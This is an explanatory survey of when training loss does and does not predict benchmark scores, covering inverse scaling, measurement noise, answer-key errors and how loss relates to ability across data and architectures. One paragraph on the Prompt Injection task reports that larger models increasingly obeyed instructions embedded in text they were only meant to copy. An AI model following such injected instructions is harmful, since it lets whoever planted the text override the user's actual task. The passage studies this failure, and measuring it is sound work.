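On PaLM, scores on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose with model size, forming a U-shaped curve, while four tasks still got worse with size and one improved throughout. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still scored below the smallest, so a U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the largest model has solved the task. A high score from a small model can also be misleading. On the logic task Modus Tollens, the one-billion-parameter model scored 100%, but the correct answer was always "Yes", so a bias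 towards that word would have been enough to get that score.

The trend can also depend on the prompt. When the team added one solved example to each Redefine prompt, accuracy at the four sizes was 64.8%, 68.2%, 67.1% and 69.1%, and the decline disappeared. The larger models could still use a new definition, but they were less likely than the smaller ones to do so without a demonstration.

Thresholds in scoring can't explain all of these declines. In Prompt Injection, one of the winning tasks, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. The task used the loss on the correct continuation instead of accuracy. This loss fell until about 10^21 FLOP of training compute and then rose in every model series, probably because larger models were better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. A developer who extrapolated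 from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the loss would keep falling, even though the metric was continuous.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on individual questions in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems out of 1,485 (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1%, while those with at least 70 billion averaged 41.5%. The gap is probably exaggerated because the researchers selected the problems for this reversal. A benchmark's total score can still rise with model size if larger models do better on enough of the remaining questions.

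### Confident mistakes

Accuracy also counts every wrong answer equally, whereas loss penalises a mistake more heavily the more confident the model was. Veličković and colleagues proved that a model can copy a string wrongly with almost no loss, a result that depends on both confidence and averaging.

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a common kind of position encoding. It assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and gives every token at least some fixed minimum probability. Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite binary string, always giving the correct digit a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, the model miscopies some other string of the same length, even though its average loss on that string is almost the same as on the prefix.

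The proof changes a single digit of the original string. In a long enough prompt, one digit affects the model's probabilities so little that the model still writes the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. The minimum probability limits the penalty for that error. If the minimum is one in a million, the penalty is at most 13.8 nats, which adds at most 0.0014 nats to the average loss over 10,000 digits. The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common or that a benchmark would contain them.

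Confidence can mislead even when each answer has only one token. Veličković and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, then

loss = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

The table applies the formula to four invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
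|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Model B is more accurate than model A, but its loss is higher because its confidence is very high even when it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.99, B would need an accuracy above 89% to have a lower loss than A. Model C is also more accurate than A but has a higher loss, because its confidence is too low when it is right. Only model D, whose confidence matches its accuracy, beats A on both measures.

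For any accuracy, the formula gives the lowest loss when confidence equals accuracy. If every model met that condition and did better than guessing, ranking them by loss would also rank them by accuracy. In this simple setting, the two rankings therefore conflict only when some models are overconfident or underconfident. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so the formula illustrates the problem but can't predict an actual model's loss.

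To see whether the conflict arises in practice, the team trained a small transformer to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 digits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss predicted the score well, with a correlation of −0.94 across the saved copies. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to score better. The copy that scored best on these strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

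The experiment followed one small model on a task that the team chose because transformers struggle to extend it to longer strings, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. But developers often want a model to handle problems unlike its training data, and in this experiment those were the problems for which choosing by loss gave the wrong copy.

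## How much of the mismatch comes from noisy and small benchmarks?

A benchmark score is an estimate of a skill. When loss falls and the score doesn't rise, the skill may have stalled, or the benchmark may have measured it badly. The likely size of the measurement error is fairly easy to calculate, so researchers can estimate how much of the mismatch between loss and score it leaves unexplained.

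### Sampling error in a score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a benchmark contains n of those questions, drawn independently. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and p, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, or roughly 8 points on HumanEval. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

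Chinchilla's lead of 7.6 points over Gopher on MMLU is about 13 times the standard error of the difference, so sampling noise can't explain it. On a test the size of HumanEval, the same lead would be only 1.4 times the standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

Loss is an average over far more observations than a benchmark score. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats. But tokens in the same document are correlated, because a document on an obscure subject is hard to predict throughout. With m tokens per document and an average correlation of r between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). For documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is 3.3. The standard error is then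 about 0.003 nats, which is still only a tenth of the small difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

Benchmark questions can also come in clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for these clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Evaluators often miss such complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

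### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models evaluated on the same test tend to get the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 550 and both are wrong on 350. Model A alone is right on 60, and model B alone on 40, so A leads by 61% to 59%. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points and the lead would mean little. A paired analysis looks only at the 100 questions on which the models differ, and gives a standard error of 1.0 points. In general, the variance of the difference is

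Var(A − B) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B))/n

where the variances and the covariance describe scores on single questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error.

Sampling also adds noise, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. At 50% accuracy on HumanEval, two models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis is unpaired and each model answers once. Pairing the models' results by question reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers per question. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise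 once the comparison is paired, so an evaluator can gain a lot of precision by sampling more answers, without writing new questions.

Detecting small differences between models requires fairly large tests. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, assuming no prediction noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores.

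### How noise weakens a correlation

Researchers often judge loss by how strongly it correlates with benchmark scores across a set of models. Noise in the scores lowers that correlation even if loss tracks the skill closely. If R is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models, and loss itself has negligible noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

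When half the variance is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64.

The share of score variance that comes from noise depends on both the models and the test. If a group of models had true scores around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, independent sampling errors on HumanEval would be as large as the real differences, and the correlation between loss and score would fall to 0.64. On MMLU, the correlation for the same group would be 0.89. The HumanEval figure is somewhat pessimistic, because the models answer the same questions and so share part of their error. Noise lowers the correlation most in studies of similar models, because their true scores differ little.

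### Fitting curves to noisy scores

Noise causes larger errors when a forecaster extrapolates. Suppose five models, each trained with four times the compute of the one before, have scores that rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a forecaster fits a line to these scores and extends it to a model with 64 times the compute of the largest, the standard error of the forecast is 1.64 times the standard error of a single score. That is 6.4 points for a test like HumanEval and 0.7 for one like MMLU, again treating the errors as independent.

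Noise in scores near chance has a larger effect when the formula uses logarithms. Krajewski and colleagues rescaled multiple-choice accuracy so that guessing gives 0, then took its logarithm. With four options, a score of 27% becomes 0.027, and a one-point error in the original score changes the rescaled score by half. At 60%, the same error changes it by only 3%. The team therefore left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

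A formula with more constants can also fit the noise more closely. That may be part of why the first scaling law Roberts and colleagues used was a poor fit for their small datasets, including HumanEval. But they didn't test this by enlarging a dataset, and the losses on some skills may not follow that formula.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

If a share e of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 1 − e, unless it repeats the mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured this share in samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model answered differently from the answer key. This method misses flawed questions on which all the models agreed with the key, so the counts are lower bounds.

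In the mathematics set GSM8K, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were badly written or had a wrong answer, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. In the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, 2 of 270 questions had these problems. The team discarded far more questions from three reading comprehension benchmarks, between 16% and 34%, mostly because it was impossible to list every acceptable answer.

Errors like these matter most for strong models. If 9% of the reference answers are wrong and a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its measured error rate would fall only from 18.1% to 9.9%. Its loss could keep improving while its score barely moved. A model can still exceed the 91% ceiling that the error count implies, because it may guess the intended answer to an ambiguous question. Leading models already scored about 95% on GSM8K.

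A forecaster can add a ceiling on accuracy to the scaling formula and estimate it from the data. Krajewski and colleagues did this and estimated ceilings of 0.903 for PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning), 0.912 for HellaSwag and 0.947 for LAMBADA. The relative error of their forecasts fell from 1.86% to 0.30% on PIQA and from 3.74% to 0.99% on HellaSwag. But the same method gave an implausible ceiling of 0.51 for one question-answering benchmark and no ceiling for GSM8K. Scores far below a ceiling contain little information about where it is, so checking the questions for errors is safer than inferring a benchmark's error rate from a fit.

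### Ranking 25 training corpora

To find out how often small experiments lead to the right choice, researchers need to train the large models that developers normally can't afford to compare. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for the choice of training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Each fully trained model received about 100 tokens per parameter.

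Their measure of success is decision accuracy. Each pair of corpora has a winner, the one whose one-billion-parameter models score higher when averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

decision accuracy = pairs ranked correctly/all pairs

With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which corpus would be better for the large models in about 80% of pairs, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The smaller models took about 2% of the compute of the large ones. The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute. One, which had separate terms for parameters and tokens, forecast accuracy with an average relative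 error of 231%, compared with 6.5% for a simpler version. That failure was not due to noise alone, because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which made the two terms hard to separate.

The compute needed to rank corpora differed greatly between benchmarks. Very small models were enough for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag required much more, and for BoolQ almost no rankings were better than guessing except those from the large models themselves.

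The choice of metric for the small models also mattered. The team compared accuracy with several continuous measures, always using accuracy to decide the winner among the large models:

- The average probability of the correct answer was at least as good as any other measure for most small models. So was the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong.
- Measures that penalise probability on wrong answers, such as the correct answer's share of the total, followed much the same path as accuracy. On about half the tasks they caught up only when the small models had nearly as much compute as the large ones.
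- With the largest budgets, accuracy and the measures that resemble it tended to overtake the raw probabilities.

On two code benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. For MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two code benchmarks, decisions based on continuous measures were correct more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large models' compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance under every metric.

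The 80% figure probably understates how well the small experiments identify the better corpus, because the large models' ranking is noisy too. Scores of one-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. At 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. If one corpus were truly better by 1.6 points, the large models' averages would put the wrong corpus ahead about 16% of the time, and a small model that ranked the pair correctly would then be marked wrong.

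### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks support good decisions. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's recent scores/average of those scores

Signal is measured across a group of models trained with similar compute, and noise across the last few checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved near the end of its training. Scores can move noticeably between these checkpoints even though the model has almost stopped improving. On ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model differed by as much as 1.7 points. The team also trained 20 models with different seeds or data orders, and found that benchmarks with large swings between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs. A developer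 can therefore estimate the noise from a single training run.

The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79 across the multiple-choice benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A benchmark with widely spread scores can still be too noisy to rank models reliably, and a very steady one may give every model the same score. The researchers chose their definition of signal from about twenty candidates because it produced the highest correlation, which slightly inflates the result, but using the relative standard deviation instead worked almost as well.

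The team used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Noise in the larger model's scores correlated with the forecasting error at 0.65, so differences in noise account for a little under half of the variation in error between benchmarks (r² ≈ 0.42). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict a score more closely than it varies from one checkpoint to the next.

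### Three remedies

Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to improve a benchmark. The simplest is to drop its noisiest parts. They ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio. The best 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, the best six subjects raised decision accuracy by 5 points. But a score on 16 MMLU subjects measures a narrower skill than a score on all 57.

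They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of flawed questions. An earlier audit had found 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. We would expect about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence.

Another remedy is to average each model's scores over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3% and reduced forecasting error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. For most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

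The largest gains came from replacing the usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer, a form of task loss. In the table, decision accuracy measures how well results from 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models, and forecasting error measures the error in predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the result with the usual score, then with bits per byte.

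| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77.0% → 83.7% | 2.3% → 0.4% |

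Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks and forecasting error on 73%. But decision accuracy in this study uses the same metric for the small and the large models. The right-hand figures therefore show that task loss in small models predicts task loss in large ones. They don't show that it predicts how many problems the large models solve.

*DataDecide* provides the missing evidence for code, where the probability that small models gave the correct answer predicted the accuracy of large models. It did not predict accuracy in mathematics, although decision accuracy rose above 80% when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by probability. One-billion-parameter models solve so few of the mathematics problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly noise, so we can't tell from either study whether task loss would predict a reliable ranking in mathematics.

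### What larger test sets would fix

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the errors that are independent across questions. It would reduce the scatter on many tasks whose scores rise overall but fluctuate, settle close comparisons between models, and reveal low success rates that show up as zero on a small test. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied the signal-to-noise method to its own benchmarks and switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full test sets where possible.

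Adding questions helps less as tests grow. Heineman and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from six benchmarks and found that all six improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. Their results for MATH suggest why. If all the noise were independent between questions, a 500-question version would be √10, or about 3.2, times as noisy as the full set of 5,000. Across four model sizes, it was only 1.9 to 2.4 times as noisy, so some of the noise must come from swings that affect many questions at once.

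BoolQ is an extreme case of noise that adding questions would not remove. The OLMo 3 team dropped it because models kept switching between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no", and more questions would only measure those swings more precisely. AutoBencher has about 33,000 questions, yet its scores were noisier than those from 300 questions of ARC-Easy. Averaging over checkpoints or seeds helps with this kind of noise, and so does using a different metric.

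Larger tests also don't remove systematic errors. If new questions come from the same source, the same share will be mislabeled. A small model that can't do a task will score at chance however many questions there are. Poorly chosen training settings can also make small-model results misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of training corpora obtained from small and large models. With standard learning rates, the rankings by validation loss had a correlation below 0.75. Using much lower learning rates for the small models raised the correlation above 0.92, with no change to the test.

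Several of the mismatches in earlier sections are too large or too consistent to be sampling noise. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions and a standard error of half a point, yet Gadre's forecasts for it missed by about 80% on two of the three corpora. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't turn a rising trend into a steady decline, so it can't account for inverse scaling on large tests. It also doesn't explain why a recurrent network is worse at recall than a transformer with the same average loss.

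*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* allows a rough limit on how much of the mismatch noise could explain. It ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks, whereas *DataDecide* trained the same kind of model on different corpora. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark scores, while a predictor based on the models' probabilities for worked solutions reached 0.81. If noise in the scores were the main problem, it would have lowered both correlations. By the formula for noisy correlations, no predictor can correlate with the scores above √R, where R is the scores' reliability, so √R must be at least about 0.81. The correlation between web-text loss and the models' true performance would then be at most about 0.36/0.81, or 0.44, even on tests with unlimited questions.

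## When do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Two models with the same loss can differ in their training data, size, training settings, tokenizer or architecture. A developer could judge every design by loss alone if loss determined what a model can do. The evidence that it does is fairly good for short multiple-choice questions when the models share their training data. It is much weaker for factual recall and multi-step mathematics, and for any comparison between training corpora.

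### Predicting one loss from another

Much of the evidence comes from loss-to-loss scaling, which relates a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six corpora, which ranged from filtered web pages to pure code. They then measured each model's loss on the other corpora and its task loss on multiple-choice questions. The losses followed a shifted power law:

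L1 = K × (L0 − E0)^s + E1

L0 is the model's loss on its own training corpus and L1 is its loss on the other text. E0 is the irreducible loss of the training corpus. E1 is the loss a model would have on the other text after learning the training corpus perfectly, so it can be well above that text's irreducible loss. K and s come from fitting the curve.

The exponent s determines whether successive equal drops in L0 produce larger or smaller drops in L1. Suppose E0 is 1.8, K is 1 and s is 0.5. When L0 falls from 3.0 to 2.8, L1 falls by 0.10, but when L0 falls from 2.2 to 2.0, L1 falls by 0.19. Downstream tasks typically had exponents below 1, so each equal drop in training loss lowered task loss by more than the one before. The exponent was above 1, and the gains shrank, when models trained on web text with little code were tested on code.

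The team fitted the curves to models trained with up to 4.84×10^19 FLOP and tested them on 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 10^21 FLOP, about 20 times as much. Most curves extrapolated well, though the task losses were noisier than the losses on whole corpora.

The same formula also links models trained on different corpora, if they have equal numbers of parameters and training tokens. A developer who has trained a large model on one corpus can train a few small models on a second corpus and predict how a large model trained on it would perform. The team tried this with FineWeb-Edu as the first corpus and eight small models trained on each new corpus. The table shows the average relative error in the large model's predicted task loss.

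| Task | Predicted from loss on FineWeb-Edu | Scaling law from the new corpus alone | Assuming both corpora give the same task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 6.4% | 7.6% | 11.5% |

In the last column, models of the same size and training length differ in task loss by 9% to 25% on average because they learned from different text. All these errors are in loss, so they don't show how well the method would predict accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also used a single training recipe, so a different architecture or optimiser might not follow the same curve.

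### Different training data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied that question using more than 6,000 saved checkpoints from Llama and GPT models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which don't use attention. They compared models that differed in one respect and checked whether the curve of task loss against validation loss moved. If the curve doesn't move, models with equal validation loss also have equal task loss.

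The size of each shift is the area between two fitted curves over a range of 0 to 2 bits per byte. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22, while changing the tokenizer, architecture, optimiser settings, model size or context length gave 0.01 or 0.02. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average vertical gap of 0.11 bits per byte for data and at most 0.01 for the other changes. Even training on a version of the Pile without duplicates, instead of the original, moved the curve slightly.

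The team's results for individual models show what these shifts look like on particular tasks. The models below have about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens. Each row compares two models with nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, and the task columns give task losses. (The Pile here is a version without copyrighted text.)

| Models compared | FineWeb-Edu loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
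|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Llama, both trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2.90, 2.90 | 3.01, 3.02 | 3.94, 3.96 | 5.27, 5.73 | 5.06, 5.26 |
| Mamba and Llama, both trained on the Pile | 3.32, 3.32 | 3.23, 3.26 | 4.14, 4.18 | 6.07, 5.96 | 5.58, 5.55 |
| Mamba trained on the Pile and Mamba trained on C4 | 3.32, 3.31 | 3.23, 2.94 | 4.14, 3.73 | 6.07, 6.34 | 5.58, 5.69 |

The two models in the last row differ only in their training data. The model trained on C4 has a much lower loss on HellaSwag and PIQA, while the model trained on the Pile does better on both ARC sets. These differences cancel, so the models' average losses over these four tasks and MMLU are almost equal, at 4.70 and 4.75. The choice of data can therefore change which tasks a model is good at even when neither its validation loss nor its average task loss shows the change.

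The first row contains an exception to the general finding. Mamba and Llama were trained on the same data and have the same validation loss, but their losses on ARC-Easy differ by 0.46, more than any gap in the last row. Slightly smaller versions of the two models differ by 0.36 in the same direction, so the gap is probably not just noise. It doesn't appear when both models are trained on the Pile.

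### Different sizes and lengths of training

Model size seems to matter little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the depth and width of their Llama and Mamba models, which ranged from about 60 million to 420 million parameters, and the points stayed on the same curve. Checkpoints from early and late in training also fell on that curve. Du and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion for GPT-style models.

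The agreement can't be exact, though. Roberts and colleagues trained models on a single mix of data and found that the best model size for a given budget was different for knowledge and code. If task loss depended only on validation loss, and always fell with it, the model size with the lowest validation loss for that budget would also have the lowest loss on every task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out a similar consequence of their own formula, which implies that the best model size is the same for every training corpus. They say this roughly holds for their six corpora and leave open whether it holds more generally.

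A small deviation from the common curve is enough to produce that result. Suppose the best size for code is 1.3 times smaller than the best size for web text, the scaling exponents are 0.35, and two models are trained with equal compute, one at twice the best size for web text and the other at half. Their losses on web text are equal, but the larger model's reducible loss on code is about 4% higher. This gap would be hard to see in a plot of whole training runs, where losses vary far more. The correspondence can therefore be good enough for rough comparisons between models but too loose for finding the best model size.

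### Different training settings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tried two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). None of these changes moved the curve noticeably.

However, models with the same loss can differ internally in ways that such a test would miss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* with models trained on artificial text from three sources: a random grammar, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Since they knew the true probability of every token, they could calculate the lowest possible loss for each source (3.196, 3.758 and 1.865) and train models until their loss came close to it. These models filled in a hidden token rather than predicting the next one.

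The team then used the models for classification tasks, such as identifying the part of the grammar that had produced a phrase. For some tests they fine-tuned the whole model, and for others they trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations. They found three ways to get different results from nearly equal pretraining losses:

- Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling continued to raise accuracy on the classification tasks.
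- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models did worse if the team had added a second training objective, designed to harm later performance without changing the pretraining loss.

A hypothetical model that works as a look-up table stores only the exact probabilities of the possible tokens, so it has the lowest possible loss. But a classifier trained on those probabilities did worse than one trained on the representations of an ordinary language model. A model can evidently learn useful structure that it doesn't need to get the probabilities right.

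Liu's team linked the differences to the flatness of the loss surface. The surface gives the loss for every possible setting of the parameters, and training looks for a low point on it. Around a sharp minimum, the loss rises steeply when the parameters change slightly, while around a flat one it hardly rises. The team measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. If every parameter receives a small, independent random change with variance v, then

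average rise in loss ≈ v × trace/2

Two minima could have exactly the same loss even if one has a trace of 100 and the other has a trace of 10,000. With v = 0.0001, the loss rises by about 0.005 at the first and by about 0.5 at the second.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, flatter ones did better on the classification tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, tends to move towards flatter minima. It estimates each step from a small random batch of text. Because text is partly unpredictable, these estimates stay noisy even after the loss has converged, and the noise keeps shifting the parameters until they settle in flatter regions. This could explain why longer training helped, although the experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW. Their separate proof that the flattest model learns the most useful features covers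 only a simplified language of matching brackets.

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, turned a related idea into a rule for choosing between checkpoints, developed mainly for supervised learning. For a new task with m training examples, they prefer the checkpoint with the lowest value of

m × loss + c × ln m

Here the loss is the lowest that any parameter setting near the checkpoint achieves on the new task. The constant c measures the model's complexity around the checkpoint, and is lower when more nearby settings also work well. With 1,000 examples, a checkpoint whose loss is 0.01 higher is still the better choice if its c is lower by more than about 1.4. Developers often don't know the later task, so Munn and Wei estimate a similar quantity from the pretraining data. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum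 improved this quantity, and models trained that way also adapted better.

In some networks, a developer can multiply the parameters of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing any output. This rescaling changes the measured sharpness, so sharpness alone can't explain ability. Munn and Wei acknowledge that their own criterion has this problem, but note that common features of modern networks, such as normalization layers, break this strict symmetry.

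The results from artificial text don't contradict the loss-to-loss curves. If two models give every token the same probability in every context, they must get the same score on any test that uses only those probabilities. The models Liu's team built differed when someone trained them further or read their internal representations, and Mayilvahanan's team did neither. Liu's team also needed losses very close to the minimum, which they say is not currently feasible for real text. (Differences can also emerge when developers fine-tune large models trained on real text.)

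### Different tokenizers

An earlier version of *LLMs on the Line* listed both the data and the tokenizer as main influences on the curve, but the latest version drops the tokenizer. When losses were measured in bits per byte, switching between tokenizers with about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens shifted the curve by an area of only 0.01.

One group of publicly released models did lie clearly off the curve. These models use weight tying, in which the same parameters represent input tokens and predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose own models don't use it, suggest that this might explain the gap, but they didn't test it.

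### Different architectures

Mamba and Llama followed nearly the same average curve. Mayilvahanan's team concluded that other architectures are unlikely to behave very differently, but experiments with two other kinds of design suggest that some do.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's experts. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared such models with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. They trained both kinds on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. The mixture models had 8 to 64 experts per layer (256 in one case) and used two per token.

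At the same validation perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on questions about world knowledge, such as those in TriviaQA, and about the same on commonsense and mathematics tasks. They did worse at reasoning only when compared with dense models that had the same total number of parameters.

Extra experts help with knowledge because they let a model memorise more, as a test on invented phone books shows. Researchers trained models to memorise lists of names and numbers, then recorded the longest list each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. A mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters per token recalled a longer list than a dense model with ten times as many. But adding experts gave little benefit on a second task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points.

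Nakamura and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with each other. At a given training loss, scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag were about the same however many experts a model had, but mathematics scores differed. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. GSM8K scores fell as the team added experts, and the task loss on the correct solutions rose too, so the scoring rule didn't cause the decline. Scores on two programming benchmarks fell similarly in separate models trained mostly on Python.

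Adding experts favoured knowledge over reasoning in both studies, but loss tracked reasoning scores in one and knowledge scores in the other. The training text may partly explain this difference. Jelassi's team trained its mathematics models almost entirely on mathematics, so their validation loss measured a skill close to the one in the benchmarks. Nakamura's team used a mixture that was only about a quarter mathematics, so extra experts could lower the loss by memorising facts from the rest.

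Nakamura's team also found that, with the number of experts fixed, changing the learning rate or the initial parameters produced gaps between knowledge and reasoning much like those from adding experts. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that optimiser settings have a negligible effect.

The other design is the looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times. A model with 4 layers looped 6 times does as much computation as one with 24 layers but has a sixth as many layer parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first trained small models directly on three artificial tasks. The table gives the models' accuracy.

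| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same compute as the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Following a trail of 32 steps back through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Solving chains of symbolic arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

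These tasks evidently need many steps of computation but few parameters. Ordinary text also contains many facts, which take parameters to store. The team trained a 24-layer, one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, along with looped models that had 4 to 12 distinct layers and used the same compute. The looped models had worse perplexity, but they came close to the 24-layer model on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat it. They lagged further behind on tasks that depend on memorised facts.

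The models in this comparison had different losses, but the result is just as much a problem for ranking designs by loss. A developer who ranked them that way would always choose the 24-layer model, even for some tasks on which a looped model with far fewer parameters performs better.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two sides mostly agree on the tasks they both tested. Seven of the nine multiple-choice benchmarks that Mayilvahanan's team used were also among the nine commonsense tasks that Jelassi's team used. Dense and mixture models with equal perplexity had about the same average score on Jelassi's nine tasks, as the loss-to-loss curves would predict. HellaSwag scores also followed loss in Nakamura's experiments.

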